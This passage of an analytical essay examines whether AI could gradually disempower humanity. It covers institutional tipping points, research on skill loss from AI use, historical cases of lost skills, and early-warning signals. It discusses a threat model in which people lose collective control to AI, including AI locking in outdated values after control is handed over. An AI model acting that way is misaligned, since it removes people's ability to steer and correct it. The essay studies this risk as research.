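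These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example also treats all institutions as equal, but an army can override most of the others, so its threshold may matter more than the total. Real declines are also messier than the example. The English monarchy lost its power over several centuries, but the decline included sudden losses and a recovery. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, the monarchy returned in 1660, and James II lost the throne in 1688.

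### Can votes and laws restore influence?

Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could do the same. Even if no one needed their labour, they could elect a parliament that taxed AI companies, reserved some jobs for humans or banned automated policing.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would still own the capital, receive its income and be able to tax any AI that earned wages. He thinks it is more likely for power to become concentrated in a few people's hands than for everyone to lose it. He guesses that a scenario in which AI alignment is technically solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

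Most people would take little comfort in humans still being in charge if a few hundred owners and officials made all the important decisions, because the public would have lost its ability to steer society together.

Votes and property rights also depend on someone to enforce them. Today's pensioners live in states that still need workers, and those workers expect to become pensioners. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could survive on paper but stop restraining an elite with powerful AI, even without a coup. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help but not solve the problem, because states and companies pursue their own goals. They would presumably have powerful AI too. The courts, police and army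 would have to carry out any laws meant to restore lost influence, so their thresholds matter most for that purpose.

People might resist well before those institutions tipped. Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedbacks that make matters worse, and leaves out organised opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Resistance like this could slow or reverse the decline, though Jedlička thinks it could also bring sudden upheaval. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If resistance works mainly when employers and governments need the people who resist, it will work best early on.

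Davidson suggests that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is reasonable if the decline is smooth and easy to reverse. But in the imaginary country, a government that waited until reliance on AI reached 50% could no longer recover four of its ten institutions by cutting back.

### Had the decline already begun?

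Ordinary people may have had less influence than this argument assumes. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agreed on most of these questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted. But if Gilens and Page are right, part of the public's loss of influence came before modern AI, and restricting AI would not undo it. Some institutions may also be closer than they look to the point where people lose influence over them for good.

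Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, and acknowledge that governments have committed atrocities. They argue that even the worst governments have been limited by their need for a living, working population, and worry that AI could remove this limit.

### Would losing control be bad?

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an AI reliably served people's interests and made better decisions than they do, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. On this view, what matters is whether people get what is good for them, and they might get more of it if they made fewer decisions themselves.

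An AI has to serve someone in particular. A tax office and a company could each have an AI that does exactly what its operator wants, while the public loses influence over both institutions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each system obedient is not enough to prevent this loss.

Handing over control permanently is riskier because people's values change. Sahoo warns that AI systems could lock in the values people held when they handed over control, and keep acting on them after people had rejected them. If governments had permanently fixed their values in 1900, women in almost every country would still be unable to vote.

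## What does the evidence show about skill loss and recovery?

If relying on AI can trap people by eroding their skills, then people's unaided skill should fall when they delegate, those whose skill has fallen should delegate more, and the loss should last after the AI is gone. Steady decline requires only the first of these effects. Experiments give the first effect fair support over short periods, but there is much less evidence for the other two. Because all of this evidence concerns skill, it doesn't show collective disempowerment.

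### Doctors with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The comparison covers 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years of experience.

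Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it, but other changes at the time may also have lowered detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, and their patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex does not capture. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. Either they lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something other than lost skill lowered detection.

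A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. But the doctors who found polyps most often did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the final rate was almost the same as the first.

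The trial's results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, but a fall from 28% to 23% would still fit the data. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and the experience this group gained during the trial could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. At the time of their unaided examinations, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary. A doctor who is used to on-screen prompts may look less carefully on days without them, then return to her old habits once the prompts stop for good. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. AI may also not have caused the Polish decline at all. The experienced Norwegians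 found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

As late as October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

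### Learning less and losing a skill

Most experiments concern people who are still learning. If those who use AI then do worse than others on a test, they may have learned less rather than lost skills they already had.

The largest classroom experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it ran in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions that covered some 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, the chatbot group did 48% better than the textbook group, and the tutor group did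 127% better. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about as well. Many pupils had asked the chatbot for solutions and copied them, and they did not notice that they were learning less.

The pupils were practising material from that term's lessons, so the 17% mostly reflects material they never learned, not skills they lost. This could matter as much as forgetting for a country that wants competent mathematicians in twenty years. But people can't brush up on a skill they never learned, and the loss falls on the next generation rather than on today's experts.

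In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well 124 adults could put six objects in order using clues, before and after a 20-minute middle phase. In that phase, two groups could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, with a larger deduction for one group than the other. A third group had no AI. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help. All three groups improved. People without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for those with the larger deduction and 1.32 more for those with the smaller one. The AI users were no less accurate at the end than the others, but those with the smaller deduction were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

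These differences are weak evidence. The gap between 1.95 and 1.32 would arise by chance almost one time in ten, even on a test that looks only for a difference in the expected direction. Wu and colleagues also found that how much of their time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked did not. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. But people chose how long to think, and those who like puzzles may both think longer and learn more.

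### Giving up sooner

AI could also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with the help of GPT-5, which had the answers ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

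This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed weak participants from the control group, but not weak participants in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment they selected people with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the last problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gaps were larger again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

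The damage was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each use.

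Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. More plausibly, the AI group missed the practice that the others got, and some of them became less willing to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have faded within hours. It might also build up over years of daily use. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments like these do not establish whether short-term effects become lasting losses of skill.

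### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people had a short lesson on clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that revised their text, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Those with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who worked alone. Yet on a later test without AI, the average person who had practised with it wrote a better letter than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large the next day, when 87% of participants came back for another test.

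In a further experiment with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI also scored higher than those who received feedback from professional editors, but only on how well their letters followed the principles taught in the lesson. Independent readers were no more likely to offer interviews to the AI group than to the editor group. The AI tool applied the same principles, so the score may have favoured people who had seen its work.

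Lira and colleagues then found that the AI helped by giving people a good example to learn from. People who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without further practice, improved as much as those who had used the tool. People who practised alone wrote no better on the next day's test than people who had not practised at all. So the AI replaced very little valuable practice, whereas the Turkish pupils would have learned a good deal from working through their problems.

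A similar result holds for studying. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, which put the average AI user ahead of about 60% of those without it, and the gain was still there a week later. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

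These findings fit the models in which AI lowers skill only if it replaces practice. They also show that AI can raise or lower skill depending on the task and how people use the tool, so a single figure for its effect on skill is not very useful. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines many such studies, found no significant difference in results by how long students used AI. That is mildly reassuring, because a harm that accumulates should be larger in longer studies. But university courses are rarely long enough to reveal a loss that takes years to develop.

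### Pilots, drivers and people out of practice

Older forms of automation provide longer records. Airline pilots have relied on autopilots for decades, and in 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. *The enrichment paradox* puts failure rates on such tasks at 38 to 44%, which would be six or seven of the 16 pilots, and treats these failures as lost skill. But the pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost, or when.

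Krakauer cites a study in which pilots' skill at flying by hand was much more closely related to recent practice than to total experience or the time since training. If recent practice matters most, pilots who resume flying by hand should get better again, which fits a steady, reversible decline better than lock-in.

The main evidence on satellite navigation comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who tested the spatial memory of regular drivers and retested some of them three years later. Spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime, with a correlation of −0.68. But they retested only 13 people, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9.

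The broadest evidence comes from people who stopped using a skill altogether. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 studies of such people. Shortly after training, they had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than roughly 92% of people fresh from training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Krakauer fitted a curve to these results and estimated that mental skills take about 48 days to reach half their eventual loss, and physical skills about 106.

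On this estimate, a tax examiner who stopped building cases would have half of her eventual skill loss within seven weeks. But the smoothness of Krakauer's curve comes from the formula used to produce it. The curve shows how fast skill fades when people stop practising, but not whether they would have stopped by choice. Most people in these studies had only recently learned the task, so the figures may overstate how quickly an experienced worker would forget.

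### Does losing skill lead to more delegation?

The loop gain is how much skill people lose for each extra point of reliance, multiplied by how much more they delegate for each point of skill lost. Suppose an examiner loses 5 points of skill when her reliance rises by 10 points. The loop gain exceeds 1 only if losing those 5 points leads her to delegate more than another 10% of her cases.

Nearly every study of AI and skill measures only how much using AI affects skill. The evidence on how much that effect leads people to delegate more is indirect. Krakauer cites an experiment in which people who had handed one task to a tool handed over more of the next, and descriptions of pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and therefore prefer the autopilot. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, so they turn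 to the AI again. They did not test whether participants wanted the AI more after using it, because they did not offer it a second time.

The study of drivers gives some evidence against the loop. Heavier GPS users did not report having had a worse sense of direction to begin with. This supports the view that GPS use caused the decline, but it also suggests that a poor sense of direction was not why people turned to GPS. They might have used it just as much with excellent spatial memory, because it is convenient. If so, losing skill would not make them rely on it more.

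In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who started out worse at the puzzles improved more. If weaker people always became dependent while stronger ones pulled ahead, the gap between them should have widened. But the puzzles lasted only an hour, which is very short, and some people who do badly on a first test are unlucky and will do better the next time anyway.

### Could any of these studies detect a threshold?

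Two measurements of skill can fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop. To tell which occurred, researchers need to follow people for longer, at several levels of AI access, and let participants choose how much to delegate. The studies fall short of these requirements in different ways.

| Study | When people did the task without AI | Longest wait after using AI | Who decided how much they used it |
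|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived and on days without it | None, since AI stayed in use | The date of the examination |
| Bastani and colleagues | After each practice session | Minutes | The pupils |
| Liu and colleagues | Afterwards, and in two experiments also before | Minutes | The participants |
| Wu and colleagues | Before and after | Minutes | The participants, who paid for it |
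| Lira and colleagues | Before, after and the next day | One day | The participants, during practice |
| Contractor and Reyes | After, and a week later | One week | The students |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before and after | Months | The trial's schedule |

The puzzle experiment comes closest to testing several levels of AI use. People with no AI made no requests, those with expensive AI averaged 3.3, and those with cheap AI averaged 6.7. Improvement was 0.29 lower in the second group than in the first, and another 0.34 lower in the third. These results fall almost exactly on a straight line, as steady decline predicts, but the estimates are so uncertain that a sharp bend would also fit.

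Krakauer proposes an experiment in which people get gradually more access to a tool and then gradually less. Pedersen and colleagues' trial comes closest to this, but it raised access only once and lowered it only once. The doctors did no examinations without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their skill dipped and recovered or never changed. They also had to use the AI when the schedule required it, so a loss of skill could not make them rely on it more.

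A full version of the experiment would take about six years if half of the eventual decline in mental skills happens within 48 days. Researchers would have to wait about eight months at each level of AI access for 97% of the change to happen, and there would be nine levels if they raised access from 20% to 100% of cases in steps of 20 points and then lowered it again. The AI would have to stay the same throughout, since a better one would shift the threshold, and few offices would agree to use the same software for that long.

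A shorter design needs only two groups. Suppose a tax authority randomly assigns 40 offices to two groups of 20. For eight months, examiners in one group may use AI on up to 90% of their cases, and examiners in the other on up to 10%. All 40 offices then switch to a limit of 50% for another eight months. Examiners decide how much of their allowance to use. Each examiner also works through a few cases without AI every month, but these alone are too few to maintain the skill.

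If decline is steady, the two groups will end up with about the same skill. If there are two stable states at this level of access, their skill levels will stay different even though both groups now have the same AI and rules. Slow relearning would also leave a gap for a while, but that gap would shrink month by month. Assigning whole offices matters because examiners copy their colleagues, so an office might have a threshold even if a person working alone does not.

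Even this experiment could miss a threshold. If two stable states exist at 70% access but not at 50%, groups tested at 50% would converge, and the result would look like steady decline. For doctors or pilots, it may also be wrong to let skills fall far enough to test for a threshold.

Krakauer suggests another test that schools could run more easily. Two classes would have the same lessons and the same time with an AI tool, but one would learn the skill first and the other would get the tool first. If there is a threshold, the order should make a lasting difference; otherwise, the classes should become more alike over the following months.

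### Getting a skill back

There is hardly any research yet on retraining after long use of AI, so the evidence on recovery comes mostly from elsewhere. Some of it suggests that people retain more skill than a test shows. Krakauer draws on a theory from memory research that separates how well people have stored a skill from how easily they can recall it. Someone who has not solved an equation for ten years may fail a test and still relearn the method in an afternoon, while a beginner would need weeks. A test on the first day without AI would miss this difference, so it would be more informative to measure how quickly each person improves.

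Sudden interruptions of AI services should, in principle, show how well people manage without them. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers there with programmers elsewhere in Europe. For a short time, less experienced Italians produced more and better code than before, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost much skill to it, and many could get around the ban. The drop in experienced programmers' productivity shows that they had come to depend on the tool, but not that they had become unable to work without it. *The enrichment paradox* predicts that regular AI failures would keep people much more skilled, but a single brief ban cannot test that.

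Organisations can deliberately revive a skill they have stopped teaching. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS made the skill seem pointless. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or disable GPS, even though GPS was still cheaper and more accurate on an ordinary day. Resuming was not difficult because the textbooks still existed, many older officers had learned the method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

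### When a whole group forgets

Recovery is harder if nobody in a group still has the skill. Three historical cases, none involving AI, show what can happen.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the several thousand people living there had a much simpler set of tools than their mainland neighbours. They had no bone tools, for instance, although archaeologists have found bone points in older layers of Tasmanian soil. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to sustain complicated skills. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but by luck or insight a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of these. Average skill changes in each generation by

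−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, ln is the natural logarithm, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill declines if N is below a critical size, which depends on how hard the skill is to copy. The critical size is about 1,700 learners if α is 8 times β, and about 4,600 if α is 9 times β. A group of 4,000 learners would therefore keep a skill with a ratio of 8 but slowly lose one with a ratio of 9.

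In the case of AI, N would be the number of people who still learn the skill, which can shrink even while the population grows. The model has a threshold, but not a tipping point in the strict sense, because losing skill does not make the group smaller. If the group grew again, skill would start to rise at the same critical size where it had started to fall, so there would be no hysteresis.

It is doubtful that this happened in Tasmania. Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that Henrich's model links population to skill only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they had found better ways to live without them, in which case "loss" is a misleading word. Nobody disputes that for thousands of years they had no neighbours who could have taught them a skill they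 wanted back.

In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland, who probably numbered fewer than 200, and killed many of the older people. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, or fishing spears. They went without them for about forty years, even though these tools would have brought them more food. A colder climate, which kept the sea frozen for longer, may have made kayaks less useful and contributed to the loss. In the early 1860s a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make the tools again. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) note that the first new kayaks looked like those of Baffin Island, not like those used elsewhere in Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit had learned from the visitors rather than from memory.

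This case shows that a group can go without a useful skill for decades. The survivors had lived among people who used kayaks, but knowing that kayaks existed was not enough for them to build new ones. The case does not show that losing a skill speeds up further loss, because the loss was abrupt and had an outside cause.

Fogbank, a classified material used in American nuclear warheads, shows that even a rich state with written records can struggle to recover a lost skill. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989 and then closed. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish an old type of warhead and needed more Fogbank. GAO reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the process, but the results were not good enough. They eventually discovered that the original process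 had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that modern cleaning methods were removing the impurity. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered, so they could not have written it down.

Production resumed in 2008. The engineers succeeded without outside teachers, but they had a large budget, some surviving records and a way to test whether the product worked. The Polar Inuit needed no records once they had teachers. Written instructions alone seem to be the weakest protection against losing a skill, because experts do not know everything that makes their work succeed.

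A tax office whose staff no longer knew how to build a case could hire retired examiners if it acted within a decade or two. After that, it would have to learn from another office that still did the work by hand, perhaps in another country. If every office had bought the same AI at about the same time, there might be no such office left. This is a reason to worry more about skills that disappear everywhere at once than about skills that only one organisation loses.

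Unlike the Polar Inuit, the office could learn from the AI as long as it was still running, just as people in Lira and colleagues' experiment learned from a letter that an AI had revised. Examiners could study the AI's case files and try to build their own. Whether this worked would depend on having someone who could tell a good case file from one that merely looked convincing. Learning this way would not help if the office needed its old skills because the AI had failed.

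## Could a threshold be detected before it is crossed?

An office that has lost a skill may need years to rebuild it, so it would help to know that a tipping point was close. The amount of AI use may give little warning. In the simple version of Frigerio and colleagues' population model, only about 5% of people use AI just before almost everyone does. The system's response to small shocks may be a better clue.

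### Slow recovery as a warning

Far from a tipping point, a system recovers quickly from a disturbance. Near some tipping points, it recovers more slowly because the feedback that drives change is almost as strong as the forces that resist it. This is called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that the slowing typically starts far from the threshold, and that the recovery rate falls smoothly to zero as the system approaches the threshold.

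Suppose a tax office normally gives 30% of its cases to AI, and the rush of tax season raises the share to 40%. With a recovery rate of 1 per month, the extra 10 points shrink to 3.7 after one month and 0.5 after three. With a rate of 0.1 per month, they shrink only to 9.0 and 7.4 over the same periods.

Slow recovery also shows up in ordinary ups and downs, because each measurement still carries much of the previous one. If random shocks arrive at regular intervals, the correlation between successive measurements is

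a = e^(−λΔt)

Here λ is the recovery rate and Δt is the time between measurements. With monthly measurements, the correlation a is about 0.37 when λ is 1 per month and about 0.90 when λ is 0.1 per month. The swings also grow as recovery slows, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. The variance of the swings is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a², so it is almost five times as large when λ is 0.1 as when λ is 1.

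The warning can still come late. In Frigerio and colleagues' simple version, the population tips when the benefit of AI, B, reaches 0.925. With the published parameters, the equations imply that recovery takes only 1.6 times as long at a B of 0.90 as at 0.60. At 0.92 it takes 3.7 times as long, but by then a further increase in B of about half a percent is enough to tip the population.

### What an office could measure

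One possible test is how fast a team regains its usual unaided performance after its AI fails. If examiners needed two days to recover in one outage, five in the next and twelve in the one after that, their manager would have reason to worry. But recovery also slows when skill is declining steadily, with no threshold ahead. The time that reliance takes to settle after tax season is a better measure, because it reflects people's choices as well as their skill.

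The office can run its own tests instead of waiting for an accident. Scheffer and colleagues note that the test shocks can be small enough not to risk tipping the system, and that testing a small part of it may be enough. A tax authority could switch off the AI in a few offices for one day each quarter. It could also look for flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in one. An office that gave most of its cases to AI in March, did them by hand in June and went back to AI in September might be flickering.

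These signals have worked in some real systems. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years, and warnings appeared more than a year before its food web had finished changing. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the signals performed well in most of the case studies it reviewed. These results may overstate how reliable the signals are if researchers mainly studied systems they already knew had tipped, since such cases cannot show how often the signals raise false alarms.

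The evidence from human behaviour is thinner. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, studied daily views of car adverts on a British website from 2018 to 2023. Events sometimes caused a burst of interest in electric cars, and these bursts faded more slowly over the years. This is consistent with an approaching tipping point, but people might have stayed interested for longer because there were more good electric cars to look at.

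### When the warning fails

Some tipping points give no such warning. Abrams and colleagues point out that critical slowing down does not precede tipping caused by random shocks or by change that is too fast for the system to follow. If a budget crisis forced an office to dismiss half its examiners, it could tip even if it had looked safe the month before. Fast change may be the more serious problem with AI, because a new model can arrive before an office has adjusted to the last one.

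Even when slowing down occurs, researchers need enough data to detect it. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) simulated a harvested population approaching collapse. When the pressure rose slowly, the warning signals were detected in every run. When it rose eight times as fast, they were detected in only 60 to 68% of runs, depending on the signal. Even the fast runs lasted up to 500 time steps, and an office that tested its staff monthly would need almost 42 years to collect 500 measurements.

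Testing more often would help only up to a point, because a skill that takes weeks to change looks the same from one hour to the next. Van der Bolt and colleagues give the example of human balance. The body corrects itself about three times a second, so 30 seconds of data, or about 90 corrections, is enough. If a skill changes over about 48 days, as Krakauer estimates for mental skills, a comparable record would take nearly 12 years, and the office would probably have replaced its AI many times by then.

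False alarms are also possible because, as Scheffer and colleagues note, the same signals can appear before a large but fully reversible change. An office that found them would know it was becoming more sensitive to shocks, but not whether it was about to get stuck.

Linked institutions are even harder to monitor. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a slow system that drives a faster one. If the slow system tips and causes the fast one to tip, the warning for the fast one typically comes only while the slow one is already tipping. Suppose a country's courts gradually tip into relying on AI over ten years, and this causes its tax office to tip in the eighth year. Records from the decades before the courts began to tip would have given little warning of the danger to the tax office.

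### A test based on the skill gap

Frigerio and colleagues propose a test that needs only a single round of measurements. In their model, people differ in skill only because they have used AI to different extents. The more skill varies across the population, the larger the gap must therefore be between those who currently work by hand and those who currently use AI:

Skill gap = variance of skill ÷ [(1 − η) × x × (1 − x)]

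Here x is the share of people using AI, and η is the skill someone would keep after using AI all the time. Suppose that 40% of people use AI (x = 0.4), that constant users would keep no skill (η = 0), and that the variance of skill is 0.12. The gap in average skill between people working by hand and AI users should then be 0.12 ÷ (1 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5. Average skill in this model is 0.6, so people working by hand should average 0.8 and AI users 0.3.

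If the measured gap were 0.2, something in the model would be wrong, at least for that population. If it were 0.5, the model would have passed a real test, because the formula holds no matter how people decide whether to use AI.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of η. If 40% of people use AI, the variance is 0.043 and the gap is 0.3, then 1 − η is about 0.6, so constant users would keep about 40% of full skill. This estimate matters because the simple version with mild crowding has no tipping point if constant users keep 73% or more of full skill.

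The test assumes that the population has roughly settled down, which is doubtful while AI use is growing quickly. It also doesn't account for differences in talent. If such differences, unrelated to AI use, raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.17, the formula would predict a gap of 0.71 even though the true gap was still 0.5. Errors in measuring skill would have the same effect. Most importantly, the test checks only whether the model describes how people gain and lose skill, not how close they are to a threshold, which also depends on how good the AI is and how much crowding reduces its value.

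Existing data cover parts of what researchers would need:

| What to measure | What it would help to show | Related data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI | Which side of the boundary a population is on | The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their use of AI |
| How long people stick with AI or manual work | How strong the lock-in could be | Frigerio and colleagues cite a study of college students as a source of such records |
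| Each person's unaided skill, on a common scale | The skill gap and the variance | The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' results without AI |
| Skill kept after long AI use | Whether there could be a tipping point | The Norwegian trial retested doctors after a period with AI |
| Speed of recovery from small shocks | Whether a threshold is getting closer | Work records from AI outages might show this |

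Combining these data would not be enough for the skill-gap test, because they come from different groups of people and the test requires measuring AI use and unaided skill in the same people at the same time.

### Signs of lost control

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Neither measurement would reveal collective disempowerment, because they would show how much people had delegated but not whether they could still change the result.

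How often officials overrule an AI seems more relevant, but the figure is ambiguous. If a minister goes from rejecting one recommendation in ten to one in fifty, she may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved. An auditor could tell the difference by planting errors in the recommendations. If officials caught 80 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 the next, they would be getting worse at checking, however good the AI was.

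A more direct measure of the public's control is whether institutions still do what elected bodies decide. Suppose parliament votes to stop audits of people on low incomes. A reviewer could record how long the audits took to stop and compare this with earlier reforms. Delays that grow from one reform to the next would be a sign that control is weakening, though they could also have ordinary causes such as staff shortages.

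A country could estimate a few thresholds in advance from public accounts. For example, it could judge when a general strike would lose its power by comparing the tax that AI companies pay with a rough guess at the minimum budget for its army, police and computers.

### Would people stop in time?

Even a good estimate of a threshold would help only if people acted on it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether people do, using 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips, while others knew only a range around 150, from which a computer drew the number after they had chosen.

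| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 condition, every group suffered it. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down between these two conditions. In their theory, cooperation can hold only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, here €15 ÷ €0.95, or 15.8 chips. If the range is wider, one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by less than its net cost.

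The students had good reason to cooperate even with the widest range. Each would have received €30 if everyone had bought every chip, against €16 if nobody had bought any. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, suggests that uncertainty about the size of the loss reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

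A warning partway through might restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. At first, most groups knew only that the total they had to contribute was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. If the midpoint of $120 is taken as the threshold, 30% of groups with no warning succeeded, compared with 40% of those given the vaguer warning and 70% of those given the more precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning contributed the $132 needed to be sure of reaching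 the threshold.

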